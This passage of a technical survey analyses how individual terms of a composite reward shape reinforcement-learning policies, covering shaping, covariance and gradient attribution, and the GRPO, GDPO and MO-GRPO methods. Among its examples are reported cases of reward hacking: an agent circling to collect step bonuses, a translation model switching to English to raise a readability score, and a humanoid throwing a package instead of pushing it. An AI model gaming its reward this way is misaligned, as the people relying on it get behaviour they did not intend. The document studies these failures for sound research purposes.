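The only term with no influence on the policy's behavior has the largest share of the total reward. Completeness has almost no share, despite its Shapley value of −10.2 points, because the trained policy forgoes the reward for long answers. The shares correctly describe the score, but not what shaped the policy's behavior. With all weights at 1 and no negative terms, the shares after training are the slopes of V* divided by their sum.

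### Choices hidden in the calculation

The formula uses absolute values because penalties make signed shares hard to read. If a robot earns 5 per episode for speed and loses 4 for energy, the total is 1 and the signed shares are 500% and −400%. With absolute values, the shares are 56% and 44%. But absolute values discard the sign, so the format term in *Mental-R1*, which is either α or −α, has an average size of α whether the model always follows the format or never does.

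Weights matter just as much. If the squared joint acceleration in *CARO* averages 4,000 and the velocity reward averages 0.8, the acceleration term makes up 99.98% of their sum before weighting but, because its weight is tiny, only about 0.1% after. Clipping and normalization can change the values again before they reach the learning algorithm. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models that supply rewards or actions in games, warns that a component's declared role may differ from its role in training. A simple safeguard is to check that the logged terms add up to the reward used in training. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) log the amount that clipping removes as a separate entry so that their totals match.

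A developer can take a term's absolute value at every step or only after summing the term over the episode. A term that alternates between +1 and −1 has an average size of 1 per step by the first method but a total of 0 per episode by the second.

The shares also depend on when in training the developer measures them. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, and they published some of the logs. One reward, meant to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, had a term that grew exponentially with forward velocity and another that grew exponentially with torso height. At the first checkpoint, the velocity term averaged 1.05 and the height term 3.26, so the height term made up 76% of the reward. At the last checkpoint, they averaged 204.21 and 3.27, and the height term made up less than 2%.

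### Constant terms

Because both answers earn the format reward equally, raising it from 10 to 1,000 would increase its share to 99.4% without changing the trained model. The developer could also rewrite brevity as a penalty of 3 for long answers instead of a reward of 3 for short ones. The difference between the two answers would still be 3, so training would produce the same policy. But that policy would almost never incur the penalty, so brevity's share would fall from 18.7% to 0.15%. A term's share can't be a measure of behavior if it changes this much while the policy stays the same. The term's variance between responses to the same prompt is the same in both versions, so it is a better measure to start with.

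A constant in the reward can affect the policy's behavior when the policy can change the length of its episodes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. A language model had written a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Suppose three of every four steps in the circle go forward. The agent then receives an average of 0.015 per step, for a discounted total of 0.015/(1 − 0.99) = 1.5 over a long episode at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, walking in circles is the better policy. A bonus of 0.02 for every step of any kind would total up to 2 and have a similar effect.

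The effect of the humanoid's posture reward is less obvious. GPT-4 concluded that it had little impact on learning because its value was nearly identical throughout training. But that value is an average per step, and the episodes grew from 32 steps to 136. The posture reward per episode rose from about 104 to 446, so the humanoid did get more reward by staying up longer. Early in training, the posture reward was about three times as large per step as the velocity reward. By the end, the velocity reward, which is also positive at every step, was over 60 times as large as the posture reward. The posture reward may well have mattered at first and become unimportant later, but only retraining without it would settle this.

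### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add a shaping term, an intermediate reward that guides the agent toward the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and the agent receives the change in potential at every step:

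F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up these rewards over an episode of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

F0 + γ·F1 + … + γ^(T−1)·F(T−1) = γ^T·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(first state) is left. The agent can't affect its first state, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. Shaping also lowers the optimal value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020).

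Suppose a robot starts 4 meters from its goal, moves 1 meter per step, and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. The shaping potential is minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 1. Walking straight there earns four shaping rewards of +1. Taking one step back first earns −1, then five rewards of +1. The shaping rewards sum to 4 on both routes, but shaping's share of the reward, measured by average absolute size per step, is 80% on the direct route and 86% on the detour.

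If the designer drops the −1 for moving away, the rewards no longer cancel, and the robot can collect +1 on every round trip by stepping back and forth. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack the potential form. Time limits can also break the guarantee. If an episode ends with the robot 1 meter short of the goal, its shaping total is 3, while a robot that never moved would get 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the potential to be zero in the last state before a cutoff too. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), even one published method for converting arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones can alter the optimal policy. A developer can test a logged term by computing its signed, discounted total for each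 episode. If that total varies between episodes with the same starting state, the term doesn't satisfy the guarantee as implemented.

#### Effects on learning

Even when it holds, the guarantee covers only the optimum. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) emphasizes that it does not cover how fast an agent reaches the optimum, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), explains that an agent that keeps a table of estimated action values makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping if its initial estimates were higher by the potential. Shaping therefore acts as a head start, or as a handicap if the potential is bad. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against assuming the same equivalence for neural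 networks.

Müller and Kudenko show that learning can depend heavily on the agent's initial value estimates. In a 25-by-25 grid, they used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which should be the best possible choice. An optimal move then earns a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every other move earns less. With initial estimates of 0, the agent soon found good routes, but its performance took much longer to become stable. Initial estimates of 0.01 solved that problem. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, the agent failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried move looks better than the optimal one, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. At −1, a poor move that earns slightly less than 0 looks better than untried moves, so the agent may keep repeating it.

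They also shifted the potential by a constant everywhere except in final states, which doesn't change the optimal policy. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 100 from the potential adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step and about 100 for the step that ends the episode. In Cart Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a cart, ending the episode early means dropping the pole. The performance of agents trained with shifts in this direction stayed close to zero throughout, while agents with no shift or the opposite shift learned faster than agents without shaping. In Mountain Car, where the agent should end the episode quickly by driving up a hill, a shift of this kind gave the best results. All results are averages over ten training runs per setting.

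How much a shaping term affects behavior therefore depends on how long training lasts. It has no effect if the agents trained with and without it reach the same optimum, but if training stops earlier, as it usually does, the term can determine whether the agent succeeds. Its share of the total reward can be large in either case.

### Penalties that work

A penalty's share of the total reward shrinks as the policy learns to avoid it. Suppose a car earns 6 per episode for speed and loses 10 if it crashes. Early in training it crashes in 40% of episodes, so the penalty averages 4 and has a 40% share. After training it crashes in 0.5% of episodes, so the penalty averages 0.05 and has a 0.8% share. If a car trained without the penalty would crash in 30% of episodes, the penalty prevents nearly all of those crashes, and a developer who removed it because of its small share would bring them back.

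A penalty for something the car would never do anyway also has a tiny share. Earlier logs help separate the two cases, since a penalty that starts large and then shrinks is for something the car did at first. But the logs don't show that the penalty caused the decline. In the *GDPO* experiments, for example, bugs became much rarer even without the bug reward.

### What the logs are good for

Logs alone can prove that a term had no influence only if the term was zero in every sample throughout training. Removing it would then have left every reward unchanged, and with the same random seed the algorithm would have produced the same policy. An average of zero at a few checkpoints is weaker evidence, because the term could have been nonzero between them or its positive and negative values could have canceled. It is still a good reason to look for a bug. An earlier version of the humanoid's reward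 had a tracking term whose logged values were all zero, and GPT-4 discarded it.

Logs also make errors of scale easy to spot, such as a penalty in the wrong units that is a thousand times larger than the other terms. A large share doesn't prove there is an error, as the format reward illustrates, but it takes little effort to check.

Terms that have stopped changing are harder to interpret, because the policy may still be improving. In another of the *Eureka* logs, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the reward's only term measured how close the object was to the target. After the first checkpoint the term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the average number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. This is probably because the simulator sets a new target after each success, so a more skillful hand spends just as much of its time far from a target.

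### Feeding the logs to a language model

*Eureka* tested these uses of the logs on a larger scale. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards and the system trained a policy on each. GPT-4 then received the best candidate with the values of its terms and the task score, recorded at intervals during training. It had instructions to rescale terms that were much larger than the rest, and to rescale, rewrite or discard terms whose values barely changed. After five rounds, the rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. When Ma and colleagues withheld the values of the terms and supplied only the task score, the average normalized score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

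So the logs helped GPT-4 write better rewards. That doesn't mean its explanations were right, because the search trained a policy on every proposal and kept whatever worked. One of the published examples is a task in which one robot hand throws an object to another. The original reward, written by a human, was

exp(−10·d − 0.2·θ)

where d is the object's distance from its target and θ is the error in its orientation. The log recorded d and θ themselves, which ended at 0.21 and 2.20, so orientation appears to make up 91% of the total. In the exponent, however, distance contributes 2.1 and orientation only 0.44. GPT-4 noticed that the orientation error had hardly changed and proposed to make the reward more sensitive to it. The formula it wrote did the opposite:

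exp(−12.5·d − 0.1·θ)

The success rate nevertheless rose from 33% to 64%. A throw counts as successful if the object gets close enough to its target position, whatever its orientation, so the change may have helped because it didn't do what GPT-4 intended.

The humanoid's next reward also scored better, at 4.37, up from 3.79. GPT-4 had rescaled the velocity and posture terms and added an energy penalty at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

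#### Later systems

Wang and colleagues tested which part of the feedback helps a language model revise a reward. The feedback consisted of the success rate and average reward from a short training run, a list of common mistakes in reward design, and automatic warnings, such as one for high reward with low success. On KeyCorridor, a task that involves finding a key and navigating a corridor, the final agents succeeded 86.7% of the time with all the feedback, 70.7% without the warnings, and 11.5% with only the success rate and average reward. The list of mistakes clearly helped, but the difference the warnings made could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −14 to 47 points. KeyCorridor agents did better without the warning for high reward with low success in a smaller test with three seeds, so that warning may have done harm. The benefit of revising rewards after a trial run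 is also uncertain. When the researchers gave the same list to models that wrote a reward only once, none of six comparisons between revised and unrevised rewards was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to *Eureka*'s statistics in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that very different failures can produce the same numbers. In one of their tasks, a humanoid must walk up to a package and push it to a target while keeping contact with it. A policy trained on a *Eureka* reward threw the package instead. The package reached the target, so neither the success rate nor the component averages revealed the problem.

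The Reward Design Agent divides the instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model watch videos of each policy. On four humanoid tasks, its policies scored 0.70 for alignment with the instructions, compared with 0.47 for *Eureka*, but they completed the task less often (42% against 52%). On twelve shorter tabletop tasks, the alignment scores were closer, at 0.95 and 0.87, so coarse statistics seem to be enough when there are few ways to succeed. In a test on one task of each kind, adding the video analysis to *Eureka* with warm-started training raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Another vision-language model assigned these alignment scores, and it may favor the same things as the model that guided the design. Even so, people can see a failure such as a thrown package in a video, but not in averaged statistics.

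The Reward Design Agent still uses the logs. In one round the humanoid pushed the package with its torso, and the video analysis used a hand-contact reward of only 0.14 at step 35 as evidence for its diagnosis. The logged values are more informative here because they come from a particular moment that is also in the video the model analyzes. The system then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the amount of contact from both hands. After such a change the reward is no longer a sum of separate terms, so the total can't easily be divided into shares.

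These systems still rely on retraining to check whether a diagnosis was right. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organizes the search for rewards as a tree, names repeated training runs as its main limitation.

Urgun and Gungor show that a term's share of the reward can mislead even when every value in the log is correct. They trained pairs of simulated cooks in a kitchen where one cook had to pass ingredients across a counter to the other. The standard shaping gave a reward of 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even one that matched no order. In 150 test episodes, agents trained on it delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 contained a single onion. Someone reading the log could have mistaken a large pickup reward for progress.

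Their other experiment changed only which cook received the intermediate rewards. The average return was 65.6 when the cooks shared these rewards and 0.4 when each reward went entirely to the cook who performed the rewarded action. The return fell in all five training seeds. A given episode would have the same team total for each term under both versions, so the terms' shares would also be the same. They repeated the test with the best reward their system had found and got almost the same result. The cook who supplied the ingredients no longer received any reward when the ingredients went into the pot, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

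## How strongly each term enters the policy update

A term's influence on the policy update depends on how much the term varies across the responses the policy samples. Its share of the total reward reflects its average size, which cancels out of the advantage. A penalty of a million for something none of the sampled responses do has no effect on the update, because it is zero for all of them.

### The covariance share

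Because the total reward is the sum of its terms, its variance splits into one piece for each of them:

Var(R) = Cov(w1·r1, R) + … + Cov(wn·rn, R)

Dividing by Var(R) gives every term a covariance share, and the shares sum to one:

covariance share of term i = Cov(wi·ri, R) / Var(R)

In the two-answer model at the start of training, half of the answers are short. For a short answer, brevity is 1.5 above its mean and the total reward is 2.5 above its mean. For a long answer, they are below their means by the same amounts. The covariance of brevity with the total is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 and the variance of the total is 2.5² = 6.25, so brevity's share is 3.75 / 6.25 = 0.6. The last two columns of the table give the retraining results as fractions of the 49.3-point rise in short answers.

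| Term | Covariance share | Leave-one-out influence | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| User rating | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | −0.2 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

The covariance share is zero for format and negative for completeness, unlike the share of reward. It doesn't predict what happens when a developer removes a term, because it doesn't account for redundancy. Its close match with the Shapley values is partly luck. If brevity and user rating each had an advantage of 10, completeness would have a covariance share of −0.05 but a Shapley value of −0.15 of the rise.

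If a small update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, the expected total reward grows at a rate proportional to Var(R), and the expected value of term i changes at a rate proportional to Cov(wi·ri, R). The covariance share of term i is therefore the fraction of the initial gain in total reward that comes from that term. Completeness has a negative share because its expected reward falls at first.

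A term can have a share of zero and still affect the policy update. Suppose term A has a variance of 1, term B has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1. The total then has a variance of 3, and A's share is (1 − 1)/3 = 0. If the developer removed A, training on B alone would lower A's average. With A in the reward, its average holds steady at first because A's effect on the update offsets the decline that B would cause.

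Developers should compute these covariances separately for each prompt and then average them. A completeness score may depend mostly on how hard the question is, and so vary widely across a batch but hardly at all between answers to the same question. Pooling the whole batch would then attribute a large share of the update to this score, even though it contributes little.

### A wide spread can crowd out a narrow one

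Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, study the correlation between a single term and GRPO's advantage. For very large groups, they prove that

Corr(ri, A) = (σi² + Xi) / (σ·σi)

where σi is the standard deviation of term i, σ is that of the total, and Xi is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. (Any weights are already part of the terms.) Take two unrelated terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.1, so the correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The covariance shares are 1/26 and 25/26, or 4% and 96%.

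A term's covariance share is its correlation with the advantage multiplied by σi/σ. The correlation alone doesn't reflect the term's size, so a tiny term can have a perfect correlation if it always varies in step with the larger ones. In the two-answer model, brevity and completeness have correlations of 1 and −1, although brevity is three times as large.

In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026) with three rewards, the third accounts for 91% of the total's variance. *CorrGRPO* changes the number that divides the total, which alters how much each group of responses contributes to the update but leaves each term's share within a group the same. MO-GRPO instead divides each term by its own standard deviation before adding them. With K uncorrelated terms, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two terms.

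Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, using BLEURT as a reward for accuracy and jReadability as a reward for how easy the Japanese was to read. On their test texts, the standard deviation of the readability scores was 2 to 3.5 times that of the accuracy scores. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting translations with the starting model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

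| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, MO-GRPO | Readability: before, GRPO, MO-GRPO | Win rate: GRPO, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.86, 0.76 | 66.0%, 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.67 | 53.0%, 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.90, 0.69 | 35.6%, 68.8% |

Under GRPO, all three models' outputs became more readable and less accurate. Llama learned to answer in English, and the readability formula gave one such answer a score of 0.99. When the researchers trained Llama to translate into Chinese using a different readability score, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

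In the paper's leave-one-out comparison, Sarashina reached an accuracy of 0.70 when Ichihara and colleagues trained it on the accuracy reward alone. Adding the readability term lowered accuracy by 0.08 under GRPO, but by only 0.01 under MO-GRPO. Here a term's weight in the update predicts its influence on behavior, at least in direction. However, the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for the scores, and the pattern did not hold for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose output became more readable under GRPO without any loss of accuracy.

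The problem seems to come from differences in reward scale, since dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, estimated in advance, also prevented it. Heavily penalizing text in the wrong language prevented it too. With that penalty, GRPO's non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate was 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

### Spread that comes from chance

A reward term can also vary for reasons unrelated to the response. A judge model may give the same answer a 6 one time and an 8 the next, and a robot may lose points because of a gust of wind. This noise increases the term's variance, its correlation with the advantage and its covariance share, but the policy can't learn anything from it.

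The first experiment in *MO-GRPO* illustrates this, although the paper presents it as a case of one reward dominating others. An agent chooses among 50 actions, each with a hidden quality. Three rewards are noisy measurements of that quality, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracts a tenth of the first. For an agent that chooses at random, we can compute the covariance shares with and without the noise.

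| Reward | Share with noise | Share without noise |
|---|---|---|
| First (noise of 10) | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| Second (noise of 1) | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Third (noise of 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The first reward appears to control the update completely, yet all three rewards favor the same actions almost equally. GRPO learned slowly here because of noise, not because the first reward favored different actions. In GRPO's total reward, the part that depends on the action has about a third of the standard deviation of the noise. MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which shrinks the noisiest one and raises that ratio to about 2.2.

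A developer can remove such noise from the measurement by scoring every response twice and taking the covariance between a term in the first scoring and the total in the second. Noise that is independent between the two scorings does not contribute to this covariance.

This check fails if the error is a fixed property of the response, because scoring the response again gives the same wrong value. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, created this kind of error deliberately. They used a hash, a fixed but arbitrary function of the text, to pick about 30% of responses and set their length reward to zero. The corruption lowered correctness by 5.9 points for a model trained with GDPO and by 10.2 points for one trained with DVAO, a method that adjusts weights by reward variance. Training without corruption had raised correctness by about 10 to 12 points,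 so DVAO lost nearly all of that gain. Each result comes from one run, but an error in the length term clearly can damage a behavior that the term does not measure.

### What normalizing each term changes

In *GDPO*'s example with two responses, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of 0.71 whether it wins on one reward or on both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains that this happens because dividing by the standard deviation of two numbers leaves only the sign of their difference. With two responses, a term therefore affects the update only if it changes which response wins, creates a tie, or breaks one.

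*GDPO* normalizes each term before adding them, which gives that response 0.71 for winning on one reward and 1.41 for winning on both, before a final normalization over the whole batch. In the paper's example with three responses, however, GDPO gives the same zero advantages as GRPO, not the nonzero ones the paper claims. The responses score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Each total is 1, so the second reward is always 1 minus the first, and the two normalized terms cancel exactly.

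Separate normalization changes each term's effective weight, sometimes drastically. In the two-answer model, it turns differences of 3, 3 and −1 into 1, 1 and −1, apart from a common factor. Completeness then cancels brevity, leaving only user rating to favor short answers. If the developer removed brevity, user rating and completeness would cancel, every advantage would be zero, and the model would stay at 50%. Removing brevity would therefore eliminate the entire rise under GDPO but change nothing under GRPO, so brevity's influence on behavior depends on both the reward and the algorithm.

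Normalization doesn't stop related terms from supporting each other either. If every normalized term has a variance of 1, the covariance between term k and the sum is

wk + (sum over the other terms j of wj·ρjk)

where ρjk is the correlation between terms j and k. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this covariance to design an update that takes correlations into account. Two copies of the same reward each get credit for the other's weight, so the feature that they share counts twice.

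#### Tool calls and captions

*GDPO* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a correctness reward that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The reported results are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
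| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did best on both measures, though a 3-billion-parameter model showed smaller gains of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The 0% format result is more informative for attribution. Dividing by the standard deviation affects all terms equally, so each term has the same covariance share within any given group whether or not GRPO does it. Yet the model learned the format under only one of these two versions of GRPO.

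The difference probably comes from how the groups combine. When all responses to a prompt are equally correct, format is the only term that varies, and dividing by its small spread makes the group's advantages about as large as those in other groups. Without the division, these groups contribute little compared with groups whose correctness scores differ by several points. A developer who averages covariance shares over groups should therefore weight each group by the size of its advantages.

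The division can also cancel out a weight, as it does for *GDPO*'s length weight when all the answers in a group are equally correct. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which trains language-model agents with a bonus for predicting what they will observe next, derives the general rule that if a term dominates the spread in reward within a group, its coefficient cancels out of the normalized advantage. For example, when every response fails the main task, a bonus with weight 0.001 produces almost the same advantages as one with weight 1.

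In that paper the bonus was potential-based, so its total over an episode stayed small. The protection this form normally gives failed because the training code normalized the rewards of individual steps, up to 200 at a time, and these rewards kept fluctuating even though their sum did not. The potential also depended on the agent's own predictions, which the original guarantee does not cover.

In *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), changing how the rewards were normalized affected an image-captioning model's score more than removing any one of them, although each score appears to come from a single model. The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter model with equally weighted rewards for precision (correct statements about the image), recall (coverage of a reference caption) and language quality. On DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training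 and 52.0 after. Removing the precision reward lowered the trained model's score to 41.2, removing recall left it at 51.8, and removing language quality raised it to 53.4. Keeping all three rewards but normalizing only their sum lowered it to 38.0.

Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result to a loss of information, since GRPO gives the same advantage to any two responses with the same total reward. That is true, but a developer who adds precision and recall has already chosen to value equal gains in either one equally. GDPO departs from that choice by changing the rewards' relative weights for every prompt. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes GDPO on related grounds, calling it another implicit way of weighting rewards that still lets their gradients interfere.

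### Narrow spreads and slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, connect the spread of a reward to the speed of learning. They prove that the time a language model needs to gain any fixed amount of expected reward grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

When the reward barely separates the model's likely responses, the gradient almost vanishes. It also provably cannot recover quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too. This puts a lower limit on the training time, which is ten times larger if the variance of the reward is a thousand times smaller.

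In one set of experiments, researchers used a high-quality reward model in place of human preferences to define the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model separately on seven rewards with the same overall scale: the true reward, five less accurate reward models, and an altered version of the true reward that ranked every pair of responses correctly but placed the scores close together. After one pass through the data, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in that reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Its accuracy on the model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in the true reward. These correlations rest on only seven rewards, including the altered version, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from. Still, training on less accurate reward models increased the true reward more than training on the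 altered version did and, early in training, more than training on the true reward itself.

The paper's algorithm subtracts a mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which amplifies small differences and should weaken the effect. The theorem also concerns the whole reward, so if one term has a narrow spread and the others a wide one, the policy can still learn quickly, but mostly from the other terms.

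Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward for one starting policy can be among the slowest for another, because a reward may give different scores to one model's likely responses but similar scores to another's. A developer can't assume that covariance shares measured on one model hold for another. The spread of scores also changes within a single run. In the two-answer model, the variance of the total reward falls from 6.25 at the start to 0.17 at the end, when nearly all the answers are short. The covariance shares stay the same here only because all the terms distinguish the same two answers.

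### Terms the policy has mastered

A term contributes nothing to the update when every response in a group satisfies it, as with the format term in *Mental-R1*. Normalizing each term separately delays this. Suppose 15 of 16 responses follow the required format. After normalization, the format term gives −3.9 to the response that fails and 0.26 to each of the others, so it has the same variance in this group as a term that half of the responses satisfy.

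Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that terms already near their maximum reduce the influence of harder terms on the update. They multiply each term's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the term's average as a fraction of its range and γ sets the strength of the discount. With γ = 0.75, a term at 95% of its maximum keeps about a tenth of its weight. They tested the method on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and one for short responses, and averaged the scores over three runs.

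| Training method | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| Discount with γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |

Under GDPO the length term was almost at its maximum, so its logged average would look flat. Discounting it still raised correctness by 8.5 points, about ten times the variation between runs. According to the formula, the length term had about nine tenths of the correctness term's weight at the start and about a quarter at the end, so most of the discount came after the model had learned to be brief. A term can therefore keep affecting behavior after its average stops changing, either by penalizing the occasional long response or by discouraging the policy from trying longer ones.

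The results also show that a policy may still need a reward term it has mastered. The length reward fell along with its weight, and a stronger discount (γ = 1) lowered it further, to 0.899. Like a penalty's share of the reward, a covariance share near zero late in training is ambiguous without records from earlier in the run.

### The size of each term's gradient

Advantages describe responses, but training changes parameters. To measure what a term does to the parameters, we can give it a gradient of its own:

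gi = E[ ∇log π(y) · wi·(ri(y) − mean of ri) ]

The gradients of all the terms sum to the gradient of the total reward, apart from the common factor that GRPO introduces. The norm of the vector gi is a natural measure of how strongly term i affects the update. Two terms with the same spread can have gradients with different norms. If one term rewards a particular opening phrase, its gradients from different responses mostly point the same way and add up. If the other rewards scattered, unrelated details, its gradients mostly cancel.

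Estimating the norm takes some care. A batch gives a noisy gradient, and noise makes a vector longer. With B independent samples, the expected squared norm of the batch gradient is

‖g‖² + (total variance of one sample's gradient) / B

For a language model with billions of parameters, the second part can be much larger than the first, so even a purely random reward would appear to have a large gradient. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) avoid this by splitting the batch in half and taking the inner product of the two half-batch gradients. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it adds nothing to the product. Scoring each response twice relies on the same principle. To save compute, they used only the gradient of the model's last attention block. For a composite reward, each term would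 need its own backward pass.

#### Why norms do not add up

The model in the two-answer example has one adjustable number, the log-odds of a short answer. At the start of training, the gradients of the terms are 0 for format, 0.75 each for brevity and user rating, and −0.25 for completeness. They sum to 1.25, but their norms sum to 1.75. A developer who turned the norms into percentages would give completeness a positive 14% and miss that it pushes against the short answer.

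With many parameters, two gradients can also be partly opposed:

‖g1 + g2‖² = ‖g1‖² + ‖g2‖² + 2·g1·g2

If the gradients of two reward terms each have a norm of 1, their sum has a norm of 2 when they point the same way, 1.41 when they are perpendicular, and 0 when they are opposed. In the opposed case, each gradient is as large as before, but they cancel and the policy doesn't change. The ratio gi·g/‖g‖², where gi is the gradient of term i and g is the sum of all the gradients, gives shares that add up to one. In the two-answer model, these shares equal the covariance shares.

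An update can even make the policy worse at a term that is in the reward. Wang, Chen and colleagues show that a small step lowers a term's own objective, as estimated from the current batch, whenever the inner product of its gradient with the sum of the other terms' gradients is negative and larger in magnitude than its own squared norm. For example, suppose term A has a gradient of norm 1, term B has one of norm 3, and the cosine between them is −0.5. Their inner product is −1.5, which outweighs A's squared norm of 1, so the update makes the policy worse at A. A's average would fall even faster if A were not in the reward, so a decline in its logged average doesn't prove that the term has no influence.

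Conflicts between reward gradients tend to appear late in training. Over 100 training steps, *ORPG* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.66 between the gradients of different rewards in the first third and 0.27 in the last. Conflicts were absent until the last third, when they reached a rate of 19%. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that conflicts increase sharply once the agent reaches the Pareto front. We should expect this increase because a policy on the front cannot improve every term at once. In one environment, pairs of objectives often had opposing gradients in 30% to 55% of training steps.

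At the optimum, the gradients from all the terms sum to zero. When the two-answer model finishes training, brevity and user rating each contribute 0.020, completeness contributes −0.007, and the KL penalty contributes −0.033. The policy stops changing, but if the brevity term were removed, the rate of short answers would start to fall. Small total updates therefore don't show that the individual terms have stopped mattering.

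Some algorithms alter the gradients before adding them. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) computes one gradient for each component of a robot's reward. When the gradient of a penalty, such as one for rough motion, opposes that of a task reward, the algorithm removes the opposing part of the penalty's gradient. A developer who uses such a method should measure the gradients after this step, since a penalty gradient that started with a large norm may have lost most of it.

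### Large gradients without large gains

Wu, Samanta and colleagues tested whether larger gradients coincide with more learning. They used GRPO to train three language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of tasks, drawing from each task equally often. One mixture combined programming, a number puzzle, mathematics and questions about financial reports. The other combined three sets of mathematics problems, one of them basic arithmetic. They defined the learning gain at a step as the average training reward over the steps just after it minus the average over the steps just before it.

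For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, yet programming had one of the lowest learning gains. In the second mixture, arithmetic had squared norms up to 33 times those of the other tasks, and its gains were the lowest after the first half of training. Neither the length of the prompts and responses nor the average reward explained the differences. Within a task, larger advantages tended to go with larger gradients, but advantages of the same size produced very different gradients in different tasks. The spread of a term's advantages is therefore a poor basis for comparing its effects on programming and arithmetic prompts.

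The researchers then drew more often from the tasks with the largest gradients. Average accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of model and mixture, by between 0.4 and 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. It should have risen if the gradient norm indicated how much a model could still learn. The researchers conclude only that large gradients are an unreliable guide to learning gains, not that they are harmful.

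To see how this can happen in a simple case, suppose the reward still to be gained on a task is ½·k·x², where x is the distance of a parameter from its best value and k is the curvature. The gradient is k·x, so its square is 2k times the remaining gain. Within one task k is roughly fixed, so a shrinking gradient means less remains to be gained. But k can differ between tasks, and a task with 33 times the curvature has 33 times the squared gradient for the same remaining gain.

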